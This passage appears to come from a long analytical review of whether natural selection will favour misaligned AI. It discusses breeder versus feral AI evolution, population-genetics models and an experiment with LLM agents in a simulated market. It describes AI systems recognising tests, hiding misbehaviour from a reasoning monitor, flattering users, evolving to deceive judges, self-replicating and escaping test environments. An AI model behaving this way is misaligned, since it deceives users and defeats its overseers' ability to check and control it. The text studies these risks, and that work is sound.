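Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals. Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction, a criterion that *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* traces to the nineteenth century. Evolution is domesticated when humans choose what gets copied, and feral when AI systems spread without human control over their copying. By this standard, AIs are more domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates. For example, people at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, which didn't come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving offspring.

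For many generations, people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. This process met Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but it produced an animal with little of the selfishness that Hendrycks expects from evolution. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to argue that AIs will undergo it, and a narrow one, in which nobody guides the process, to predict that they will be selfish. They add that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal.

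In his appendix, Hendrycks had rejected the distinction between artificial and natural selection because breeders compete too. A company may want to select for safety, but if that makes its AIs less competitive, it loses business to companies that don't. Competition therefore mostly determines what people choose, so he argues that nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. He adds that people often can't choose again once they depend on a system, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one. The philosopher Robert Brandon, whom *The causes of COVID-19* quotes, likewise rejects the distinction, calling artificial selection "just one type of natural selection".

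The argument about competing breeders is the best reply to the analogy with dogs, but it works only if competition puts breeders who select for what people want at a disadvantage. If a careful company's revenue falls by 5% a year relative to a reckless rival's, after 20 years the ratio between them is about 36% of what it was. If customers or courts punish recklessness, the same arithmetic favours the careful company. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They make a similar argument about nuclear power, which early critics expected competition to make more dangerous.

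But plane crashes are sudden, public and easy to blame on somebody, whereas a company may never lose a customer over an AI that quietly cuts corners. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its inner workings are opaque. They don't think this makes selection blind, since breeders selected for traits for millennia without knowing any genetics.

An AI might also work out which traits people are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this, but object that the argument presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their objection works against a purely evolutionary account of selfishness, though it is less reassuring if a flaw in training could produce the first selfish AI.

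### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In their abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, which correspond to domesticated evolution, from "ecosystem" scenarios, which correspond to feral evolution. They also describe recent techniques that push AI towards ecosystem scenarios.

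The three authors think the analogy with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected for milk, size or colour, none of which helps a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans control other species. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for ways around the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The three authors want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

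Boudry replied in an essay, part of which also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then condensed his argument into a letter to PNAS. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that greater ability needn't bring a wish to dominate, because chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. That is little reassurance about AIs that know about the world beyond chess. He is more persuasive about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that the PNAS paper describes as a step towards an ecosystem. The program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and keeps the new agent if it does well on tests. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing bugs and solving programming problems, so people still decide what reproduces.

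The authors also argued that nobody is in charge when developers release models that anyone can copy and modify, because hobbyists, competitors and criminals then all do some of the selecting. A company might breed an AI for docility, and a social media platform might then select for whatever keeps users online. Boudry considers this domestication by many breeders, much as thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops. He thinks such varied breeders are less likely to produce one selfish type. He also thinks an AI designed to be addictive would be harmful in the way cigarettes are, because of what people wanted from it.

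He may be right that this isn't blind evolution, but it can still harm users. An AI that serves the platform by wasting its users' time is misaligned with those users. Domesticated evolution can therefore support the claim that some misalignment is inevitable, but it offers much weaker support for the fear that AIs will come to pursue their own survival.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2 July 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare disasters. Simple statistics supports the point about rare disasters. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems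 replicated themselves without explicit instructions or copied themselves by exploiting security holes. But it concedes that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The ability makes feral evolution possible but doesn't show that feral evolution has begun.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that breeders will see only behaviour, but says this was true of all domestication until recently. He argues that current models do not deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's propagation does not depend on whether its deception works. The claim about propagation seems too strong, because a model that flatters its users may keep more of them, and its maker may then build the next model on it.

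One commenter on that essay objected that AIs were already going feral, citing OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such an escape removes one barrier to feral evolution, but the copies would also have to keep copying themselves, with heritable differences, for many generations. Neither side of the exchange reports a case of this. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve.

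### AIs that direct their own evolution

Even if humans lost control of AI, its evolution might not be blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that AIs intelligent enough to design their successors would choose those successors' traits with foresight, and ask why a superintelligence would subject itself to trial and error.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, provide a model that helps to answer this. In each generation, the environment is in one of two states. The first occurs with probability $p$, and only individuals that chose action $a$ then leave successors. In the other state, only those that chose action $b$ do. A lineage in which a fraction $f$ choose $a$ grows fastest in the long run when $f = p$. Any other choice costs it, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

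$$R = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.19, and after ten generations a typical lineage is about a seventh of the size it could have been.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting after the environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its $f$ and the population improves only because better lineages outgrow worse ones, which can take arbitrarily long if good lineages are rare at the start. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learnt. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

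If the agents test their variants against the wrong target, however, they converge on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants gets them there sooner, even as their scores improve. Selection continues, because lineages that do badly in reality grow more slowly, and it can eventually correct the population, though perhaps not soon. But it favours whatever grows fastest, which helps humans only if that is also what they want. In this model, foresight speeds up adaptation without ending selection.

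### Stopping selection

Natural selection needs all of Lewontin's conditions, so removing any one of them would stop it. People could do this by making copying exact, leaving only one AI in existence, or agreeing worldwide on what is allowed to spread.

Exact copying is technically easy. Suppose that a model occupies $10^{13}$ bits and that each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during copying. A single copy would contain about ten million errors. If the copier instead makes five copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error survives only if at least three of the five copies have the same bit wrong. This has a probability of about $10 \times (10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-17}$ if errors are independent, or about one wrong bit in every 10,000 corrected copies of the model.

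Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of goals, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. If they are right, goals don't inevitably drift over time.

However, error correction protects only what somebody has decided to preserve. It doesn't stop a rival from building a different AI, or an AI from learning on the job and becoming different from its copies. An owner could reset the AI every night, but would fall behind competitors whose AIs kept learning. Because of such competition, the most durable institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe need enough power to defend themselves against outsiders. Exact copying also preserves mistakes, so a world that froze its AIs' values in 2030 would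 keep whatever was wrong with them.

A single dominant AI would have no rivals to select against it. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the broader term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a machine or a world government. A singleton would still have to police its own parts, because selection could occur among them. Selection among the cells of a human body sometimes produces cancer, even though the cells descend from one fertilised egg and copy their DNA very accurately.

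This solution has a severe drawback, because the claim that any misalignment means doom is most plausible in a world with only one AI in charge. Someone who wants a single AI because they fear evolution must therefore be confident about aligning it.

Worldwide coordination could change which AIs prosper while still allowing many to exist. Bostrom describes futures in which competition gradually eliminates everything people care about, even as life becomes more complex and intelligent. He argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a global policy that changed which traits succeed. One country's policy wouldn't be enough if countries without it grew faster.

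Such a policy would require monitoring computer use everywhere, and whoever did the monitoring could abuse that power. It would also have to work nearly perfectly if the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research is right that imperfect control breeds resistance. Boudry supports banning self-replicating agents but finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting feral ones. As evidence, he notes that the computer virus race has gone on for decades without a catastrophe and that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The comparison holds only if the defending AIs remain about as capable as the escaped ones.

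### What would make selection unavoidable?

In Lewontin's minimal sense, selection is already acting on AIs, because developers build on models that succeed and abandon models that fail. To call it unavoidable in a form that people can't steer, one would have to believe all of the following:

1. Several distinct lineages of AI will persist, because no company, government or AI will be able to eliminate its rivals.
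2. AIs will inherit traits accurately enough for the advantage those traits bring, as the inequality for $u$ and $s$ requires.
3. Either competition will override what breeders want, or AIs will escape from breeders and copy themselves.
4. Every arrangement for controlling this will eventually fail.

The claim of inevitability rests mostly on the fourth belief, which depends on how the risk of failure changes over time. If control has a constant 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every decade, the chance that control ever fails is only about 18%. Hendrycks's word "incessantly" fits a world where the risk stays roughly constant because competitors keep probing for weaknesses. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a world where the risk could fall almost to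 zero, if someone first gains enough power to keep it there.

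## Whether selection favours misaligned AIs

Natural selection could make a population of AIs more or less aligned with people, depending on which AIs leave more successors. Hendrycks expects misaligned AIs to leave more. He argues that an AI gains from having fewer scruples, and that the forces that lead animals to help one another won't lead AIs to help humans.

### Fewer constraints, more options

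Hendrycks's example of the two rules, "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law", relies on a simple fact about choice. An agent under the looser rule can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and some other things besides. If $A$ is the set of legal actions, $B$ is the larger set and $v(x)$ is the profit from action $x$, then

$$\max_{x \in B} v(x) \ge \max_{x \in A} v(x).$$

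An agent that always picks the most profitable action earns at least as much when it has more actions to choose from, and it can gain from breaking the law even if it rarely does so. Suppose one job in 20 offers a chance to double the profit illegally without anyone noticing. An agent that takes every such chance earns 5% more than one that takes none. If owners copy agents in proportion to their profits, the lawbreaking agent also leaves 5% more successors.

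The inequality holds only if an action brings both agents the same profit. A bank might refuse to share its passwords with the agent under the looser rule, and that agent would then earn less even from honest work. The agent also has to judge correctly when it will escape notice. If it misjudges one time in ten, a fine of ten times the illegal gain wipes out its advantage on average. Hendrycks partly anticipates this, because his loosest agents break the law only when the profit outweighs the fine. Regulators would have to set a high enough fine for every kind of offence, and fines don't deter offences that nobody notices.

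An AI can also spread just because it is hard to switch off. Once its owners have built it into their daily operations, it tends to survive whatever its goals are. In the extreme case, which Hendrycks calls "fitness convergence", AIs can rewrite their own values. An AI that values anything besides its own spread gives up some growth to pursue it, so AIs that value only their own spread outgrow it.

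His historical evidence is weaker. He argues that competition has eroded the safety properties of AI for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning because it performed better. Deep learning systems learn from data or practice, and nobody fully understands the result. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems are more misaligned, since an opaque system can still do what people want. The trend mainly makes misalignment harder to detect.

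Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, for behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless is selfish in this sense, even if it does exactly what its owner wants. Some of the misalignment he predicts is therefore with workers or the public, and competition among firms already produces plenty of that. This kind of misalignment gives little reason to expect AIs to stop obeying their owners.

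### Why AIs might not evolve to help humans

Natural selection sometimes favours helping others. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed. In some chains of bacteria, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the rest with nitrogen. Hendrycks argues that the usual explanations of such behaviour apply poorly between AIs and humans.

One explanation is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, helping spreads if

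$$rb > c,$$

where $r$ is the relatedness between helper and recipient, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the recipient has and $c$ is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an act that costs the helper one offspring must give a sibling more than two. Hendrycks's own sentence about the rule has the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. Humans and AIs have a relatedness of about zero, so no benefit is large enough. Copies of one AI model, by contrast, are nearly identical, so kin selection would favour cooperation among AIs, perhaps at humans' expense.

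Animals also help when they expect something in return, from the recipient or from others who hear about it. If a helper loses $c$ by doing a favour and gets back $b$ with probability $p$, it gains on average only if $pb > c$. Hendrycks accepts that this could sustain cooperation while humans have something to offer, but expects $b$ to shrink as AIs surpass us. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, because ravens can do little for them.

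Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, has a similar limit. A group of AIs gains by including humans only if the humans contribute something. Competition between groups also encourages hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but attack other troops.

Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. This requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans and that AIs would act on them, and he doubts that all three hold. For example, an AI convinced that only the total amount of pleasure matters might replace humans with digital minds that need less space and energy.

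These arguments make it unlikely that AIs left to themselves would evolve kindness to humans, but they matter much less while humans control which AIs get copied. Dogs aren't our kin either, and breeders made them docile by choosing which ones reproduced. Humans also still control the computers, money and electricity that AIs need, which makes $b$ very large for now. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* presents a model in which the accuracy of human rewards replaces relatedness in a version of Hamilton's rule, so well-targeted rewards can make full alignment the fittest behaviour. But the rewards have to reach the lineage that helped. If a helpful AI makes people richer and they spend the money on every kind of AI, its rivals gain as much as it does without giving anything up.

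### Being useful and seeming useful

Customers are the obvious source of such rewards. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expected a system that didn't do what we want to be "severely unfit and soon die out". They add that regulation and liability laws can make safety profitable, and that an AI with many uses will face many different tests, devised by people with some foresight. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that because people select AI for usefulness, it becomes submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. On this view, the danger is that an AI will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make those people more extreme.

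But sycophancy is a kind of misalignment. Someone who asks an AI whether a business plan is sound usually wants to know the answer, and flattery could cost them their savings. So even if this optimistic reply is right, selection by customers can still favour misaligned AIs, though not power-hungry ones.

Hendrycks made a similar prediction about flattery in 2023. Developers reward an AI for answers that people think are right, so when people are wrong, an AI that repeats their mistakes does better than one that corrects them. Whether selection favours such AIs therefore depends largely on how quickly customers can tell a useful AI from one that only seems useful. A traveller soon finds out that an AI booked the wrong flight, but an investor may never find out that an AI's advice was mediocre.

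Tests can also favour AIs that only appear aligned. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that changed how the engine ran during US emissions tests, so the cars passed without being clean on the road. An AI that recognised a test could likewise behave well only until the test ended. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* treats the rapid spread of "evaluation awareness", language models' ability to notice that they are being tested, as a sign that appearing aligned has evolutionary value. Penalising misbehaviour can also teach AIs to hide it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

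Suppose misaligned AIs would leave 5% more successors than aligned ones, but testers catch and discard a fraction $d$ of the misaligned AIs in each generation. A misaligned AI then leaves an average of $1.05(1-d)$ successors for each one an aligned AI leaves. This is less than one if $d$ is above about 4.8%, so catching one misaligned AI in 20 is enough to turn the advantage into a slight disadvantage.

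This encouraging result assumes that all misaligned AIs are equally easy to catch. If one variant passes every test, its $d$ is zero, and it spreads with the full 5% advantage while testers remove the variants they can catch. Hendrycks thinks something like this happened to humans. Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, yet both persist, partly because many people behave badly only when they expect to get away with it.

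Boudry and Friederich doubt that natural selection would produce such a variant in AIs. It would take many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without designers noticing the change and selecting against it at any stage. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. As with selfishness, though, a flaw in training could produce the first such AI in one step, and selection could then spread it.

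### Supply and advantage

Misalignment can persist in a population for two reasons. Developers may keep producing misaligned AIs by accident, even though those AIs do badly, or misaligned AIs may leave more successors than aligned ones. Biology has examples of both. Some severe genetic disorders persist because new mutations keep causing them, although people with the disorders have few children. Drug-resistant bacteria spread through hospitals because resistance helps them survive.

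The Price equation, which adds the effect of selection to the effect of imperfect copying, can separate supply from advantage. Count a misaligned AI as 1 and an aligned one as 0, so that the average is the misaligned share of the population, $q$. Let $w_M$ and $w_A$ be the numbers of successors that misaligned and aligned AIs leave, and let $u$ be the fraction of an aligned AI's successors that turn out misaligned. If misaligned AIs have only misaligned successors, the share changes in each generation by

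$$\Delta q = \underbrace{\frac{q(1-q)(w_M - w_A)}{\bar w}}_{\text{advantage}} + \underbrace{\frac{(1-q)\,w_A\,u}{\bar w}}_{\text{supply}},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average number of successors. The advantage term is positive if misaligned AIs leave more successors than aligned ones and negative if they leave fewer. It is zero when $q$ is zero, because selection can't spread a trait that no AI has. The supply term is never negative, and it can introduce misalignment into a population that had none.

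### If misaligned AIs have the advantage

Suppose that 99% of AIs are aligned, that aligned AIs leave 5% fewer successors per generation than misaligned ones and that copying is perfect. In the first generation, the misaligned share rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. The ratio of aligned to misaligned AIs starts at 99 and shrinks by 5% each time, so after $t$ generations it is $99 \times 0.95^t$. It reaches one, meaning that half the population is misaligned, when

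$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{-\ln 0.95} \approx 90.$$

The misaligned share grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. It is only about 9% after 45 generations, grows by about 1.3 percentage points per generation around the halfway point, and reaches 99% after 180 generations. An observer who saw only the first third of this process might think there was nothing to worry about.

It is much less clear how long 90 generations would last. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* treats one cycle of training and deployment as a generation lasting three months to a year, so half the population would be misaligned after 22 to 90 years. Software agents that rewrote themselves every day would reach that point in three months, if selection could act on the new versions that quickly.

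Starting with a smaller share of misaligned AIs delays their spread surprisingly little. If only one AI in a million is misaligned at the start, instead of one in 100, the population is still half misaligned after about 270 generations. The size of the advantage matters more. If aligned AIs leave 20% fewer successors instead of 5% fewer, a population that starts 99% aligned is half misaligned after about 21 generations.

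Misaligned AIs can spread through a population that starts with none if training sometimes produces one. A single new variant can disappear by chance before it spreads. By a standard approximation in population genetics, the probability that it takes hold is about twice its advantage, or roughly 10% here. But if a new misaligned AI appears in each generation, the chance that none of the first 50 takes hold is about 0.5%.

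### If misaligned AIs are at a disadvantage

Now suppose that customers and testers select against misaligned AIs, so that these leave 5% fewer successors than aligned ones, but that one in 1,000 successors of aligned AIs turns out misaligned. Selection alone would eventually remove the misaligned AIs, but new ones keep appearing, so their share settles at the level where the two rates balance.

To find that level, let an aligned AI leave one successor and a misaligned AI leave $1-s$, where $s$ is the disadvantage. The average is then $\bar w = 1 - sq$. The aligned share can stay constant only if the number of aligned AIs grows at the same rate as the population, so $1-u = 1-sq$, and therefore

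$$q = \frac{u}{s} = \frac{0.001}{0.05} = 2\%.$$

Suppose 200 AIs in a population of 10,000 are misaligned. The 9,800 aligned AIs produce about ten misaligned successors by accident and the 200 misaligned AIs produce 190, so the next generation also has about 200 misaligned AIs. A population that starts with no misaligned AIs reaches 1% misalignment after about 14 generations and then approaches 2%.

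The result depends on the ratio between the error rate and the disadvantage, so it can be tiny or enormous:

| Disadvantage of misaligned AIs | 1 copy in 10,000 goes wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% misaligned | 20% | All |
| 5% | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

In the top right corner, misaligned AIs take over even though each leaves fewer successors than an aligned AI does. They leave only 0.5% fewer, while aligned AIs lose 1% of their successors to misalignment in each generation. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". Harris (2026) explains in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that a population at a tall, narrow peak of fitness can lose so many offspring to mutation that a population on a lower but broader plateau outgrows it. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this. If few designs are aligned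 and many are misaligned, alignment resembles the narrow peak, and being slightly more popular won't stop aligned AIs from being outgrown.

The error rate in this calculation is the rate at which new training or modification makes an aligned AI misaligned, not the rate at which computers miscopy files, which can be practically zero. Misalignment can arise this way unexpectedly. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* cites the finding that further training on a narrow set of maliciously written code can make a model broadly misaligned. Developers can also reduce the misaligned share by repairing misaligned AIs, not just by copying them less. If retraining fixed 5% of misaligned AIs' successors in each generation, the share would settle at about 1% instead of 2%.

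### AIs that design their successors

These calculations treat misalignment as an occasional accident in copying. But an AI that designs its own successor might produce one very unlike itself. Harris models this with an infinite tree of programs, in which each program proposes successors with certain probabilities and no program appears twice. Humans set the fitness function by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get, but they can't control which successors the programs propose.

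Harris proves that even this much control doesn't guarantee progress. If each program designs exactly one successor and every successor is worse than its parent, fitness falls forever, because humans have nothing better to choose. A program's long-run success depends on how fast all its descendants multiply, averaged over many generations, so a mediocre program that designs good successors can beat an excellent program that designs bad ones.

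He then proves that fitness does converge to the highest reachable level, $f^*$, under two assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, $\eta$, of proposing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. The share of programs with fitness noticeably below $f^*$ then shrinks to zero.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose that the highest reachable fitness is 2 and that $\eta$ is 10%. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. An unlocked program can have a fitness of up to 2, but at least a tenth of its successors are locked, so it has at most 1.8 unlocked successors. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less also grow more slowly than the fit locked copies, which therefore eventually outnumber everything else. The same reasoning works for any threshold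 closer to 2.

Both assumptions matter. If fitness has no limit, up to nearly 90% of the population in this example can repeatedly have zero fitness, even while a few programs become fitter than any before them. If programs have a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as themselves but don't lock it, the population's average fitness may swing up and down indefinitely. Locking is also assumed to stop faulty copies, so Harris's population ends up without a permanent misaligned remainder like the 2% above. However, that population eventually consists almost entirely of AIs that never change.

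Convergence is good news only if humans reward what they actually want. Harris considers a case in which an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving its human judges. He assumes the two are independent and successors inherit them separately. If both assumptions of the convergence theorem also hold, the population evolves towards the highest reachable levels of capability and deception. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 3. AIs that reach both maximums score 13, while equally capable honest AIs score 10 and become ever rarer. This happens even though humans control every allocation of computing power, so human control of reproduction isn't enough to rule out selection for deception.

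The conclusion depends on deception helping AIs gain computing power. If judges could detect deception and reliably took computing power away from deceptive AIs, the same theorem would imply that the population evolves towards honesty. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. AIs might still find ways to cheat on the task, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. Objective criteria are easier to set for programming than for medical advice or teaching, where it is hard to define a good result without asking somebody.

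Harris acknowledges how simple his model is. The AIs in it don't communicate, form coalitions, combine their designs or adapt to what humans do. The theorems also describe only what happens eventually, not how long it takes.

### Inevitable in what sense?

Some misalignment is nearly certain in any large population of AIs that keeps changing, because training and modification will sometimes produce misaligned AIs. If each new AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misaligned, the chance that 10,000 new AIs are all aligned is about 0.005%. Avoiding this would take flawless training, or an end to training new AIs and modifying old ones. Hendrycks's claim that some amount of misalignment is inevitable is therefore very plausible, but in this sense it gives little reason to fear a takeover. The misaligned share of the population stays small as long as the error rate is much lower than the selective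 disadvantage of being misaligned.

If misaligned AIs had a lasting advantage, the consequences would be much worse, because they would keep spreading until hardly any aligned AIs were left. But the Price equation does not imply that the advantage term is positive. Hendrycks calls the risk a question of degree, but the direction of selection matters at least as much as its intensity. Intense selection against misaligned AIs would increase $s$ and reduce their share.

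Selection can also change direction. In the example with a 5% advantage, suppose regulators step in after 45 generations, when 9% of AIs are misaligned, and turn the advantage into an equally large disadvantage. After another 45 generations, the share is back to 1%, provided the misaligned AIs haven't found a way to escape the regulators. Germs have often escaped human efforts to control them. As Boudry notes in Quillette, smallpox is the only infectious disease humans have eradicated so far.

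Selection could also produce a stable mix of aligned and misaligned AIs. Hendrycks mentions that stable populations in nature often contain both honest and deceptive organisms. The same could happen among AIs if cheating worked best when it was rare. Suppose that misaligned AIs have a 5% advantage when hardly anyone expects them, but customers check more carefully as cheating spreads, so the advantage disappears once 20% of AIs are misaligned. Their share would then settle at 20%. Misaligned AIs would be a permanent part of the population without taking it over, though few people would call that share small.

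The calculations also assume that many AIs go wrong independently, but copies of one model share its flaws. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If they all shared a model, a defect in it could have affected every agent. If five equally popular model families made up the whole population, its misaligned share could only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. A figure of 2% could at best be an average over many years, most with no misalignment and a few with a great deal.

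Finally, a small share of misaligned AIs does little damage only if the damage is roughly proportional to the share. Harris proves that when expected benefit to humans depends smoothly on fitness and has upper and lower limits, it converges along with fitness. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, this guarantee fails, and the expected outcome can be disastrous even when nearly every program is as fit as possible. For example, if 2% of a million AIs are misaligned, and each of those has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any generation, the risk is about 2% per generation. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 90 generations is more than 80%, even though the misaligned share never grows.

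## What experiments with competing AI agents have found

Whether misaligned AIs leave more successors than aligned ones is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study it with small populations of language models. Some experiments remove agents that do badly and replace them with modified copies of successful ones, which is natural selection in Lewontin's sense. Others let a single agent learn from experience. This learning can also make an AI behave worse, but that doesn't show that bad behaviour spreads because badly behaved AIs outcompete the rest.

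### A market for sums

The clearest test of selection comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 20 large language model (LLM) agents in a market and gave all of them the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a newcomer, whose prompt was Claude's rewrite of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, chosen at random.

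In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token market, they paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token they wrote. At first, the average agent got 37% of the problems right and wrote about 310 tokens, so it lost roughly 210 units a round in either market and could expect to go bankrupt within about five rounds. To break even, it had to get 80% of the problems right in the accuracy market or write only 100 tokens in the token market.

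The researchers didn't tell the agents how the market calculated payments, and gave them no feedback or memory. The instructions for rewriting prompts didn't mention the payment rule either. The agents therefore couldn't plan ways to beat the market, so behaviour could change only because some prompts were copied more than others or because the rewriting itself tended to change prompts in a particular way.

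To measure the push from rewriting, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without any money. They removed two agents at random in each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of agents that they also chose at random. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
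| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correcting for the number of tests), so it may be due to chance, but Claude may also tend to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. The Price equation would count that as an effect of copying, not of advantage. The fair comparison is therefore with the neutral populations at the end. Accuracy was significantly higher than theirs in the accuracy market and significantly lower in the token market. The accuracy market's longer answers could still be due to rewriting, because their length didn't differ significantly from the neutral condition's.

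Rewriting could account for up to half of the rise from 37% to 94%. The true share is probably lower, since the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, compared with two in the neutral condition. In the token market, selection thoroughly overcame any push towards care from rewriting. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founding agent. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", whereas prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations.

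### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, which takes tokens, so accuracy and token use are what biologists call correlated traits, meaning traits that change together because they share an underlying cause. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between the two was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it came from the model and not from the market.

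The Price equation shows how selection on one trait moves the other. Let $x_i$ be the number of tokens that agent $i$ writes, $z_i$ its accuracy and $w_i$ its number of successors. Suppose that successors depend only on tokens, so that $w_i = a - b x_i$ for some positive $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i) = -b\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, z_i).$$

The rule for $w_i$ doesn't include accuracy, but selection lowers accuracy whenever wordier agents are more accurate. On Godfrey-Smith's stricter definition, the market never selected for inaccuracy, because being wrong didn't help any agent survive, but a customer would still have received wrong answers.

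This makes it hard to control AIs through incentives, because rewarding or penalizing one trait can change another that nobody is watching. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a correlation they already knew about, and others may be much harder to anticipate. But correlations can also help people. If honest models tended to be more capable, customers who paid only for capability would get more honesty too.

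The collapse in accuracy counts as misalignment only in the broadest sense, as a mismatch with what a customer wants. The agents did poor work but deceived nobody. Pilgrim and colleagues say the collapse resembles selfishness as Hendrycks describes it, since the agents kept their costs low while giving useless answers, but no agent was pursuing its own interest.

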